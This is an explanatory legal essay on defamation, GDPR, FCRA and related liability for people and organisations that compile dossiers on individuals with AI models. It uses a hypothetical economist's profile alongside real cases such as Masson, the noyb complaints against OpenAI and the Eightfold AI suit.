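Emailing a dossier to one colleague can count as publication under defamation law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* points out that publication needs only one reader and that the law has always covered personal letters. A few states, including Georgia, make an exception for messages between employees who need the information for their work. Elsewhere the email normally counts as publication, and the sender has to rely on a privilege, a rule that protects certain communications even if they are false.

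The Restatement sets a more lenient standard for people who only deliver a document. They are liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that it is defamatory. An assistant who forwards an attachment unread might fall under this standard, but a manager who reads the dossier and sends it to the board as the office's research probably wouldn't.

English law has a similar "repetition rule". Flascher (2023), a media lawyer, writes that a person who repeats a chatbot's falsehood in an article, research paper or email to a third party can be liable for it, and so can their employer.

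### Whether it is careless not to check

In the United States, as in suits against AI companies, a subject who is a private person must prove negligence, and one who is a public figure must prove actual malice. Both standards are easier to apply to an analyst than to a language model, because an analyst can have doubts and ignore them. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, adds that fault may be easier to prove against users because their prompts, the model's output and their later actions leave a record.

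Unchecked use is arguably careless because chatbots are well known to make mistakes. They come with warnings, and Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* notes that industry guidance tells people to verify output before relying on it. One call to Northmere would have exposed the error about Farrowby. Talkers (2026), a trade publication for talk radio, warns that failing to check an AI-generated accusation against readily available sources may be negligent if the subject is a private person. It expects a public figure to argue that repeating a serious accusation unchecked was reckless.

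St. Amant v. Thompson (1968) gives that argument some support. The US Supreme Court's examples of stories that suggest recklessness include one based entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call and one from an informant whom the publisher has obvious reasons to doubt. A chatbot with a reputation for inventing things looks rather like that informant.

The analyst's defense is strongest when the subject is a public figure. St. Amant requires that the publisher actually had serious doubts about the truth of the statement, and failing to investigate doesn't prove that on its own. An analyst who believes the model gets 95% of its claims right has no particular reason to doubt any one of them. The Georgia court in the Walters case held that OpenAI wasn't at fault merely for knowing that its model made mistakes, and an analyst could argue the same. The Daily Record (2025), a Maryland legal and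 business newspaper, also expects actual malice to be hard to prove against a person who relied on AI, unless there were clear red flags.

But the 95% is an average, and most claims in a dossier are things like job titles and dates. Accusations can be much less reliable. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 dossiers, 1,500 of the 30,000 claims are false. Ten of the subjects have a disciplinary record, and the model reports all ten. If one in 100 false claims is a disciplinary finding, the dossiers also contain 15 false findings, so 60% of the findings are wrong. True accusations are rare in most professions, so even a low error rate can produce more false accusations than true ones. An analyst who has never thought about this may honestly believe a false accusation, which would probably defeat a public figure's lawsuit. Honest belief is a weaker defense against a private subject, because negligence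 depends on what a reasonable person would have done.

The actual malice rule can discourage researchers from checking accusations. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that a publisher with no obvious reason to doubt a story needn't investigate it, but that one who does investigate can't ignore the doubts that turn up. If a public figure sues, an analyst who never opened the link beside an accusation may therefore be in a stronger legal position than one who opened it, found nothing about Farrowby and used the claim anyway. However, US courts treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of recklessness.

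No court appears to have decided whether repeating a chatbot's claim unchecked is negligent or reckless. The law firm Benesch raises the question about Frederick Riehl, the journalist in the Walters case, who never published ChatGPT's accusation. Riehl's knowledge that ChatGPT made things up helped OpenAI win, but it would have been strong evidence against him if he had published the accusation without confirming it.

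*Defamation by AI*, a 2026 paper, proposes a negligence test that varies with the context for organisations that deploy a model, and the actual malice test, adapted to the documented risk of hallucination, for people who only use one. A consultancy that sells dossiers from its own tool would probably be a deployer, and an analyst who types questions into ChatGPT would probably be a user. A think tank that gives all its staff a dossier tool could be either.

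### Altered quotes and Masson v. New Yorker

The leading U.S. case on false quotes is the Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued the journalist Janet Malcolm over a magazine profile, later a book, that quoted him at length. Six of the passages he complained about did not match anything in more than 40 hours of taped interviews.

The Court held that deliberately changing a speaker's words counts as a knowing falsehood only if the change materially alters the meaning. It rejected Masson's argument that any deliberate change is enough, except to fix grammar or syntax, because even reporters with a recording have to edit rambling speech. Five of the six passages could meet the Court's test.

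| Printed quote | What the tapes contain | Could a jury find a material change? |
|---|---|---|
| Masson was "like an intellectual gigolo" to two senior colleagues | He was "a private asset but a public liability" | Yes |
| He changed his middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No |
| A colleague asked him to keep silent because it was honourable, but "he had the wrong man" | The same remark, after the colleague had also suggested that silence might get him his job back | Yes |

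Masson did say the words in the last passage, and the dispute was over what Malcolm left out. A model that trims a quote for a dossier can cause the same problem.

The Court described two ways an invented quote can injure someone. It can attribute a false fact to the speaker, as when an official appears to admit a conviction he doesn't have. It can also suggest an unpleasant trait or attitude, whether or not what it says is true. The Court's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus, which could have damaged his reputation if it had been invented. People believe a damaging quote more readily than criticism from somebody else, since few people speak against their own interests unless what they say is true.

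Suppose Farrowby told a committee, "Tarnbeck paid my train fare to one workshop, and I declared it." If a model shortens this to "I declared the train fare that Tarnbeck paid," the meaning is the same and she has no claim. If it writes "Tarnbeck has always looked after me," still in quotation marks, it turns a declared train fare into something like a confession. The analyst might defend this as a reasonable interpretation of what she said. The appeals court accepted that defence for Malcolm, but the Supreme Court rejected it because quotation marks indicate that the writer is reporting words, not interpreting them. Without the marks, the analyst would have more latitude to interpret ambiguous words, but Farrowby's weren't ambiguous.

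Farrowby would still have to prove fault. Malcolm had done the interviews herself, but an analyst who pastes in a model's quote may not know that anything has changed. An analyst who asked the model to make the quotes punchier would find it harder to plead ignorance. If The New York Times's AI-generated summary of Pierre Poilievre's views was faithful to them, printing it as a quote was bad journalism but probably not defamation under the Masson test.

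Masson eventually lost. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a second jury found that some of the quotes were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not written them with the recklessness required for liability.

### Defences open to a policy office

Small errors usually don't create liability for defamation if the substance is true. The Digital Media Law Project's *Defamation Privileges and Defenses* cites a court that found it substantially true to report that a boxer had tested positive for cocaine when he had actually tested positive for marijuana. If Northmere really had disciplined Farrowby for hiding payments, getting the year wrong would probably not matter.

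"Farrowby is too close to the battery industry" sounds like an opinion, but readers may assume the writer knows about payments, and US courts can hold a writer liable for an opinion that implies a false fact. The opinion defence works best when the dossier lists true facts and lets readers judge them. In England, the defence requires that the writer honestly held the opinion and that an honest person could have formed it from facts that existed at the time, so a payment invented by a model can't support it.

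For internal dossiers, the most useful defence is the common-interest privilege, which covers messages between people who share a legitimate interest in the subject, such as colleagues choosing a speaker. In many US states, a private subject can overcome it only by proving that the sender knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which is in effect a public figure's burden of proof. English law has a similar privilege. Carelessness alone doesn't defeat it, but sending the dossier to people who have no need for it can.

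Congressional staff have even stronger protection for legislative work such as preparing for a hearing, but it doesn't cover everything an office sends out. In Hutchinson v. Proxmire (1979), the US Supreme Court held that the protection didn't cover a senator's newsletters and press releases.

The fair report privilege protects accurate accounts of official records, such as court files and parliamentary minutes. It offers little protection when a model has invented the record or garbled its contents. It also wouldn't cover an analyst who accurately summarised a judgment against Odile Farrowby the dentist but put it in the dossier on Odile Farrowby the economist.

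Some US courts also recognise a "neutral reportage" privilege, which dates from a 1977 case. *Start Spreading the News* (Buell, 2018) describes it as protecting neutral news media that repeat libellous statements by reputable figures. An analyst would struggle to argue that a chatbot is a reputable figure or that an internal memo is news.

A label such as "AI-generated, may contain errors" is unlikely to excuse the office, just as calling a claim a "rumour" would not excuse a newspaper, in an example from The Volokh Conspiracy. The label could even help the subject's case because it shows that the compiler knew the claim might be false, which is another reason to leave out an unconfirmed accusation.

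Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for other people's posts, might also protect an analyst who forwards a chatbot's answer by email. It covers any "user" of an online service as well as the provider, and in Barrett v. Rosenthal (2006) the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted somebody else's article online. The analyst could argue that the AI company provided the information. A ruling that a model's words are the company's own would support that argument, though it would hurt the company. The argument is weaker if the analyst edited the answer or asked leading questions, and Section 230 doesn't cover a printed report.

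In England, under the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to the subject's reputation. Courts look at the statement's actual impact, so an email to one person may not meet this test unless that person is, for example, deciding whether to hire the subject.

The same Act protects statements on matters of public interest if the publisher reasonably believed that publishing them served that interest. Flascher cites a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, Serafin v Malkiewicz, under which the belief is reasonable only if the publisher first made the checks reasonably expected of them. She concludes that a person who unknowingly repeats a chatbot's falsehood can't use this defence. That is probably right if the person never checked the claim, but too strict for an analyst who phoned Northmere and got a wrong answer, since the defence exists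 to protect careful people who turn out to be mistaken.

### One false claim in notes, a memo and a report

The risk from the invented disciplinary finding against Farrowby depends heavily on where the analyst puts it. The table assumes that nobody checked the finding and that she is a private person for the purposes of the claim.

| | Private notes | Staff memo | Published report |
|---|---|---|---|
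| Has the analyst published it? | No, if nobody else reads them | Yes, in England and most US states | Yes |
| Fault she must usually prove in the US | None, as she has no claim | Knowledge or recklessness, because of the common-interest privilege | Negligence |
| Her main difficulty in England | No publication | Privilege and the serious-harm threshold | Proving serious harm |

In private notes, the sentence is only a lead to follow up. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* discusses a similar argument for protecting AI companies, that output can be a valuable start to the user's own research. The argument fits the notes as long as they stay private. If the analyst keeps them in a shared folder and a colleague reads them, a court could find that the analyst carelessly published them.

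Suppose the analyst emails the sentence to 12 colleagues who are choosing speakers, and they drop Farrowby, who loses a $3,000 fee. She has suffered a real loss, but even if she finds out why, she still has to overcome the privilege. The analyst's chat history could help her, particularly if it includes a warning that the model had found no source. Her case would be much stronger if Northmere had told the analyst that the claim was false and the analyst had then sent the memo to someone else, because that would be a new publication by a person who knew the truth.

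If the think tank publishes the report on its website, the privilege for internal messages no longer applies, and Farrowby's employer, funders and critics can read the claim. The think tank is likely to be liable along with the analyst. However, if Farrowby has campaigned publicly on battery policy, a US court may treat her as a public figure on that subject. She would have to prove actual malice, and an analyst who simply trusted the model might not be liable.

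Publishing the report could also expose the analyst to a claim for false light, which many US states recognise as a privacy claim. The claim can cover false statements that don't damage the subject's reputation, but the statements must reach the public at large and be highly offensive to a reasonable person. The subject must also prove that the analyst knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true. A made-up claim that Farrowby supports nuclear subsidies would probably not be offensive enough.

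### Few suits against the people who repeat AI errors

Very few people appear to have sued a publisher, consultant or researcher over false statements written by AI. Lambert gives the hypothetical example of a reporter who asks a chatbot about a college football player and, without checking, prints that he was arrested, when the arrest was of another player with the same name. The real cases in his survey are all against AI companies. Deloitte partially refunded the Australian government for a report that credited Lisa Burton Crawford with a nonexistent book, but the refund did not compensate Crawford. Satterfield (2026), in *When AI defames, is a human to blame?*, describes a defamation case involving a University of Tennessee coach as a test of AI-generated content, so a court may soon have to address the question.

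Cases are probably scarce because most subjects never see the dossier, many errors aren't defamatory, and publishers often correct or retract the errors that somebody spots. Suing a small institute may also cost more than the institute could pay.

A recent verdict shows how expensive a false claim can be when none of this protects the publisher. In August 2026, an Alabama jury awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a college basketball player (Dickerson, *W.Va. natives help secure $9.25M verdict against NY Times*, 2026), because The New York Times had wrongly reported that he was at the scene of a fatal shooting (The Game Nashville, *Jury rules N.Y. Times defamed Bama hoops player*, 2026). The case wasn't about AI, but a model that confuses two people can easily make the same kind of error. A policy dossier has far fewer readers than the Times, so damages would normally be much smaller.

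## Data-protection duties towards the people profiled

A false claim that Odile Farrowby opposes nuclear subsidies probably isn't defamatory, but it can still break data-protection law, which regulates how organisations collect, use and store information about people. A dossier can break this law even if it is accurate, and Farrowby doesn't have to show that it hurt her reputation or that anybody was careless.

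Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, kept a lobbying file on more than 200 people in France. Guérin-François recounts in *A file for lobbying purposes* that the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, fined the company €400,000 over it in July 2021. The file held business contact details and scored each person from 1 to 5 on influence, credibility and support for Monsanto, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines. Monsanto broke the law by not telling people they were in the file and by not having the required contract with a subcontractor. Keeping such a file isn't illegal in itself. Lawyers for Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, found close to 1,500 people on similar lists, mostly in the EU, according to International Business Times.

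### What the GDPR requires of a compiler

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers information about any identifiable living person, including information that is already public. It doesn't protect companies or associations. It can apply to organisations outside Europe that monitor the behaviour of people there. An American institute that compiles one profile of a Lisbon economist may fall outside it, but an institute that tracks European legislators' statements every week probably doesn't. Britain kept very similar rules after leaving the EU.

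Most duties fall on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use the data. A think tank is the controller of its own dossiers. For work done by consultants, the fullest guidance is the *Guide pratique du RGPD à destination des professionnels des affaires publiques*, which four French lobbying and public-relations associations (AFCL, APAP, A-CAP and SCRP) wrote in consultation with the CNIL in 2024. If the client sets the aim and the consultant chooses whom to cover and what to record, both are usually controllers. Monsanto argued that only its agency, Fleishman-Hillard, was responsible, but the CNIL disagreed.

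Suppose a Paris consultancy has a model compile a dossier on Farrowby's policy positions for an energy company. Five entries test the duties:

| Entry | Duty it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "In March 2024 Farrowby opposed public subsidies for new nuclear plants unless the state took a share of the profits" | Lawful basis | Acceptable |
| "Opposes nuclear power" | Accuracy | Correct it |
| "Probably votes Green" | Protection of political opinions | Delete it |
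| "Has told relatives she wants to leave Northmere" | Lawful basis | Delete it |
| Her work email address | Notice | Tell her, or leave it out |

A controller needs a lawful basis for using personal data, which for a dossier is normally "legitimate interests". The controller must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and weigh that aim against the subject's interests, including her reasonable expectations. The French guide accepts this basis for professional information and publicly stated views, even those of a little-known official who signed a published report. It advises against using remarks made only to family or within a private circle, because people don't expect lobbyists to collect them.

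Political opinions need a further justification. The GDPR prohibits using data that reveal them unless an exception applies. The most useful one here covers information that the person has "manifestly made public", and the guide's examples are press conferences, published hearings and newspaper columns. The difference between a reported and an inferred position therefore matters legally. Farrowby made her view on subsidies public by telling a committee, but she has never said how she votes.

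In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so it covers wrong guesses too. In another case decided that year, Austrian Post had used demographic data to estimate people's affinity with political parties, and one man, offended by the party it assigned him, claimed €1,000. The Court held that a breach alone doesn't entitle somebody to compensation, but that the harm doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. Consultancies could argue that a view on reactor subsidies is technical and not political, which may work for some entries but not for a guess at somebody's vote.

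The accuracy duty requires a controller to take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data, and to keep data up to date where necessary. The entry "Opposes nuclear power" fails this duty because it is broader than the view Farrowby expressed in the transcript. A dated entry is easier to defend because it stays true even if she changes her mind.

### Telling the subject

A controller that collects data about a person from anyone else must tell that person what kinds of data it holds, why it holds them, where the data came from and what rights the person has. It must do so within a month, or by the time it first contacts the person or passes the data on, if that is sooner. The consultancy would therefore have to tell Farrowby by the time it sends the dossier to its client.

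There is an exception if telling people would take disproportionate effort. AFCL, APAP, A-CAP and SCRP suggest that it can apply when a file contains no contact details, covers highly visible people, uses only publicly accessible data and isn't intrusive. They weigh these indications together. Anyone who relies on the exception still has to publish a general privacy notice. On this approach, adding an email address weakens the case for the exception, because it turns a file for understanding a debate into one for contacting people.

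The exception looks weaker for a machine-compiled dossier. The guide assumes that a professional decides whom to include, and it treats relying solely on an algorithm's results as more intrusive. It also excludes files that detail people's opinions without being limited to a specific issue, and a model produces such a file when it fills in a form covering every policy area. The guide describes the possibility that somebody might lose a contract because of a file as purely theoretical, but policy offices do use dossiers to decide whom to invite. Since lobbyists' associations wrote the guide, a court might well be stricter.

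According to BDK Advokati's *CNIL refuses to let Monsanto off the hook*, Monsanto argued that the people in its file would have little interest in being told about it because the data were public, they could expect to be listed, and the company had never used the file, but the CNIL still fined the company.

The subject's other rights are hard to use if she hasn't been told about the dossier. Once Farrowby knows about it, she can demand a copy, and the consultancy normally has a month to answer. She can have errors corrected and gaps filled, so she could insist on adding her condition about profits. The consultancy must then normally tell its client about the correction. She can also object to the dossier, and the consultancy must then stop using it unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh hers or needs the data for a legal claim. If her objection succeeds, she can have the data erased.

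Correcting a dossier doesn't change the model that wrote it. If the consultancy requests a new profile next year, the same error may come back, so the consultancy should record the correction and check new versions against it.

### Exemptions for journalism, academic work and research

If reporters had to warn everyone they investigated, many stories would never appear. The GDPR therefore tells each country to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including journalism and academic, artistic and literary work. Countries have done this differently:

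| Country | Who can use the exemption for journalism | Could a think tank's published profile qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Anyone informing the public who follows rules of journalistic ethics | Yes, if the think tank adopts such rules |
| France | Professional journalists who follow their profession's ethics | Probably only as academic expression, which has its own exemption |
| United Kingdom | Anyone preparing material for publication who reasonably believes that publishing it is in the public interest | Yes, where complying with a duty would be incompatible with that purpose |

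National exemptions from data-protection law can also be too broad. Austria's Constitutional Court struck down a blanket exemption for media companies in 2022 because it left no room to weigh the subject's interests.

The published decision closest to a think tank's situation concerns EU DisinfoLab, a Belgian non-profit that studies disinformation. In 2018 it analysed tweets about the Benalla affair, a scandal over an aide to France's president. It used data on 55,000 accounts and sorted more than 3,300 of them into four political groups. The non-profit and a volunteer researcher also posted the raw data online, including some users' profile descriptions. More than 200 people complained.

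In *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (Autorité de protection des données, 2022), Belgium's regulator accepted that the study was journalism, so the NGO didn't have to tell people in advance, since doing so could have jeopardised publication. Belgian law didn't yet require journalistic ethics rules. The regulator refused the separate exemption for scientific research because the NGO had no record of how it used the data and no public privacy policy. It held that even journalism requires a risk assessment for sensitive profiling on this scale, and a contract with any supplier that processes the data. An office that pastes names into a chatbot may well need such a contract too.

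The NGO pointed out that the tweets were public and that Twitter's terms mentioned research. The regulator replied that public data are still personal data, and that the NGO could have replaced the names with codes or restricted access to the files. The regulator had planned only a warning and a reprimand, but the CNIL objected and pressed for a fine. The NGO paid €2,700, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, and the researcher paid €1,200. An office that published all its provenance records to show how carefully it had checked a dossier could repeat the NGO's mistake.

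A think tank may therefore qualify for an exemption when it compiles a dossier for something it will publish. A dossier for choosing speakers or a lobbying firm's file for a client is harder to defend as journalism, which the EU's Court of Justice defines as disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public. The research exemption also suits dossiers badly, because its main safeguard is to remove or disguise names wherever possible, and a dossier is useless without the name.

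### The noyb complaints against OpenAI

The subject can also complain about the company whose model produced the false statement. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who lives in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence, according to Fortune (2025). None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children, Euronews (2025) reported. Those details would make the story more convincing to anyone who knew him, and someone checking only that the page was about the right man could miss the error.

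noyb (2025), a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a complaint for Holmen with Norway's data-protection authority on 20 March 2025. Norway isn't in the EU but applies the GDPR. The complaint relies on the accuracy duty and asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model. By June 2025 the Irish authority had taken the lead, and noyb still listed the case as pending in about November 2026, 20 months after filing.

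The group had already complained to Austria's data-protection authority in April 2024 about ChatGPT's handling of a person's date of birth. The authority tried conciliation, then passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. The case was still pending in late 2025, according to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Neither complaint appears to have led to a decision.

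Italy's data-protection authority acted faster, temporarily stopping OpenAI from processing Italians' data in March 2023, partly because ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. It lifted the order a month later, after OpenAI agreed to several changes, including a way for people to ask the company to erase inaccurate information. OpenAI said that correcting the information was technically impossible at the time.

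Disclaimers probably don't satisfy the accuracy duty. A noyb lawyer, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, argues that a company can't spread false information and then add a small note saying it may be untrue. A task force of European regulators similarly found in 2024 that warnings help users but aren't enough to comply with the duty.

### Whether a model can correct a fact it has learned

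In the birthday case, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Somebody can correct a date in a database by overwriting one field, but no single one of a language model's billions of parameters holds the birthday.

Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people can demand corrections to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, was more cautious that December. It said that regulators must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The privacy group noyb argues that the law applies to the output however the system is built, and that a company that can't meet the accuracy duty shouldn't generate statements about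 people.

Companies have several partial remedies. They can block a name, but that also removes true information and affects everyone with that name. They can connect the model to a search engine. ChatGPT no longer tells the false story about Holmen, and noyb attributes this change to web search, though the same model might still produce the story without it. Companies can also retrain the model or edit its parameters. Researchers have changed individual facts this way, but the edits often don't carry over to related questions and can damage the model's other knowledge.

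None of these remedies guarantees that the error won't return. In Holmen's case, there may be no stored falsehood to remove. If no training text accused him of murder, the model generated the accusation where it lacked information, and the remedy would be to make it decline to answer.

An office that compiles a dossier can't argue that a false statement in it is too difficult to correct, because the statement is ordinary text in a file and the office can correct it in a minute.

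### Dossiers used for hiring in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. Some states have privacy laws, but California's, for example, largely exempts publicly available information and non-profit organisations. The closest federal rule for dossiers is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, which covers much more than credit.

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates consumer reports. These include information about a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life that a consumer reporting agency supplies for decisions about jobs, credit or insurance. An agency is, roughly, an organisation that regularly assembles or evaluates such information for a fee to supply it to others.

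The same dossier can therefore be a consumer report in one setting and not in another. If a consultancy regularly sells dossiers on job candidates and an institute buys one before hiring Farrowby as research director, that dossier is probably a consumer report. It probably isn't if a committee buys it to choose witnesses, because the committee isn't hiring her. The Act probably also doesn't cover an institute whose own staff research her with a chatbot, unless the chatbot's maker counts as an agency.

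If the Act applies, the institute must tell Farrowby in writing that it wants a report, get her permission, and give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. The consultancy must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" and investigate anything she disputes, usually within 30 days. The subject of a policy dossier in the United States otherwise lacks these protections.

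Profiles from the web have fallen under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) before. Spokeo, a people-search site, paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle federal allegations that it had marketed profiles to recruiters without following the rules. Thomas Robins pursued his own suit over a profile that wrongly described him as married, well off and holding a graduate degree. He was out of work and argued that the errors made him look overqualified. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that he had to show a concrete harm, and an appeals court decided the next year that he had. Flattering errors can therefore matter under the FCRA, though they would rarely support a defamation claim.

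The suit against Eightfold AI will test how far the Act covers AI systems. Eightfold sells software that ranks job applicants, and its customers include Microsoft and Chevron. Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued on 20 January 2026. They allege that the company compiles data scraped from social media and other online sources into "hidden" reports that applicants can't correct, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Epstein Becker Green explains that the software allegedly scores each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5 and attaches labels such as "team player" or "introvert". Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists the case in federal court in northern California, although it began in state court.

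In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it isn't a consumer reporting agency, because it makes software that employers use to analyse information from applicants for their own use. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the request.

Much depends on where the data come from and who assembles them. A tool that only sorts the CVs an employer has received is closer to what Eightfold says it provides. A vendor whose model searches the web for a named candidate and writes a profile is closer to what the applicants allege, and would find Eightfold's defence harder to use. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that the Act can cover background dossiers and algorithmic scores that employers buy from outside companies. It withdrew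 the guidance in May 2025, so the courts will have to decide without it. Even a complete victory for the applicants wouldn't help Farrowby if a committee dropped her from a hearing because of a false dossier.
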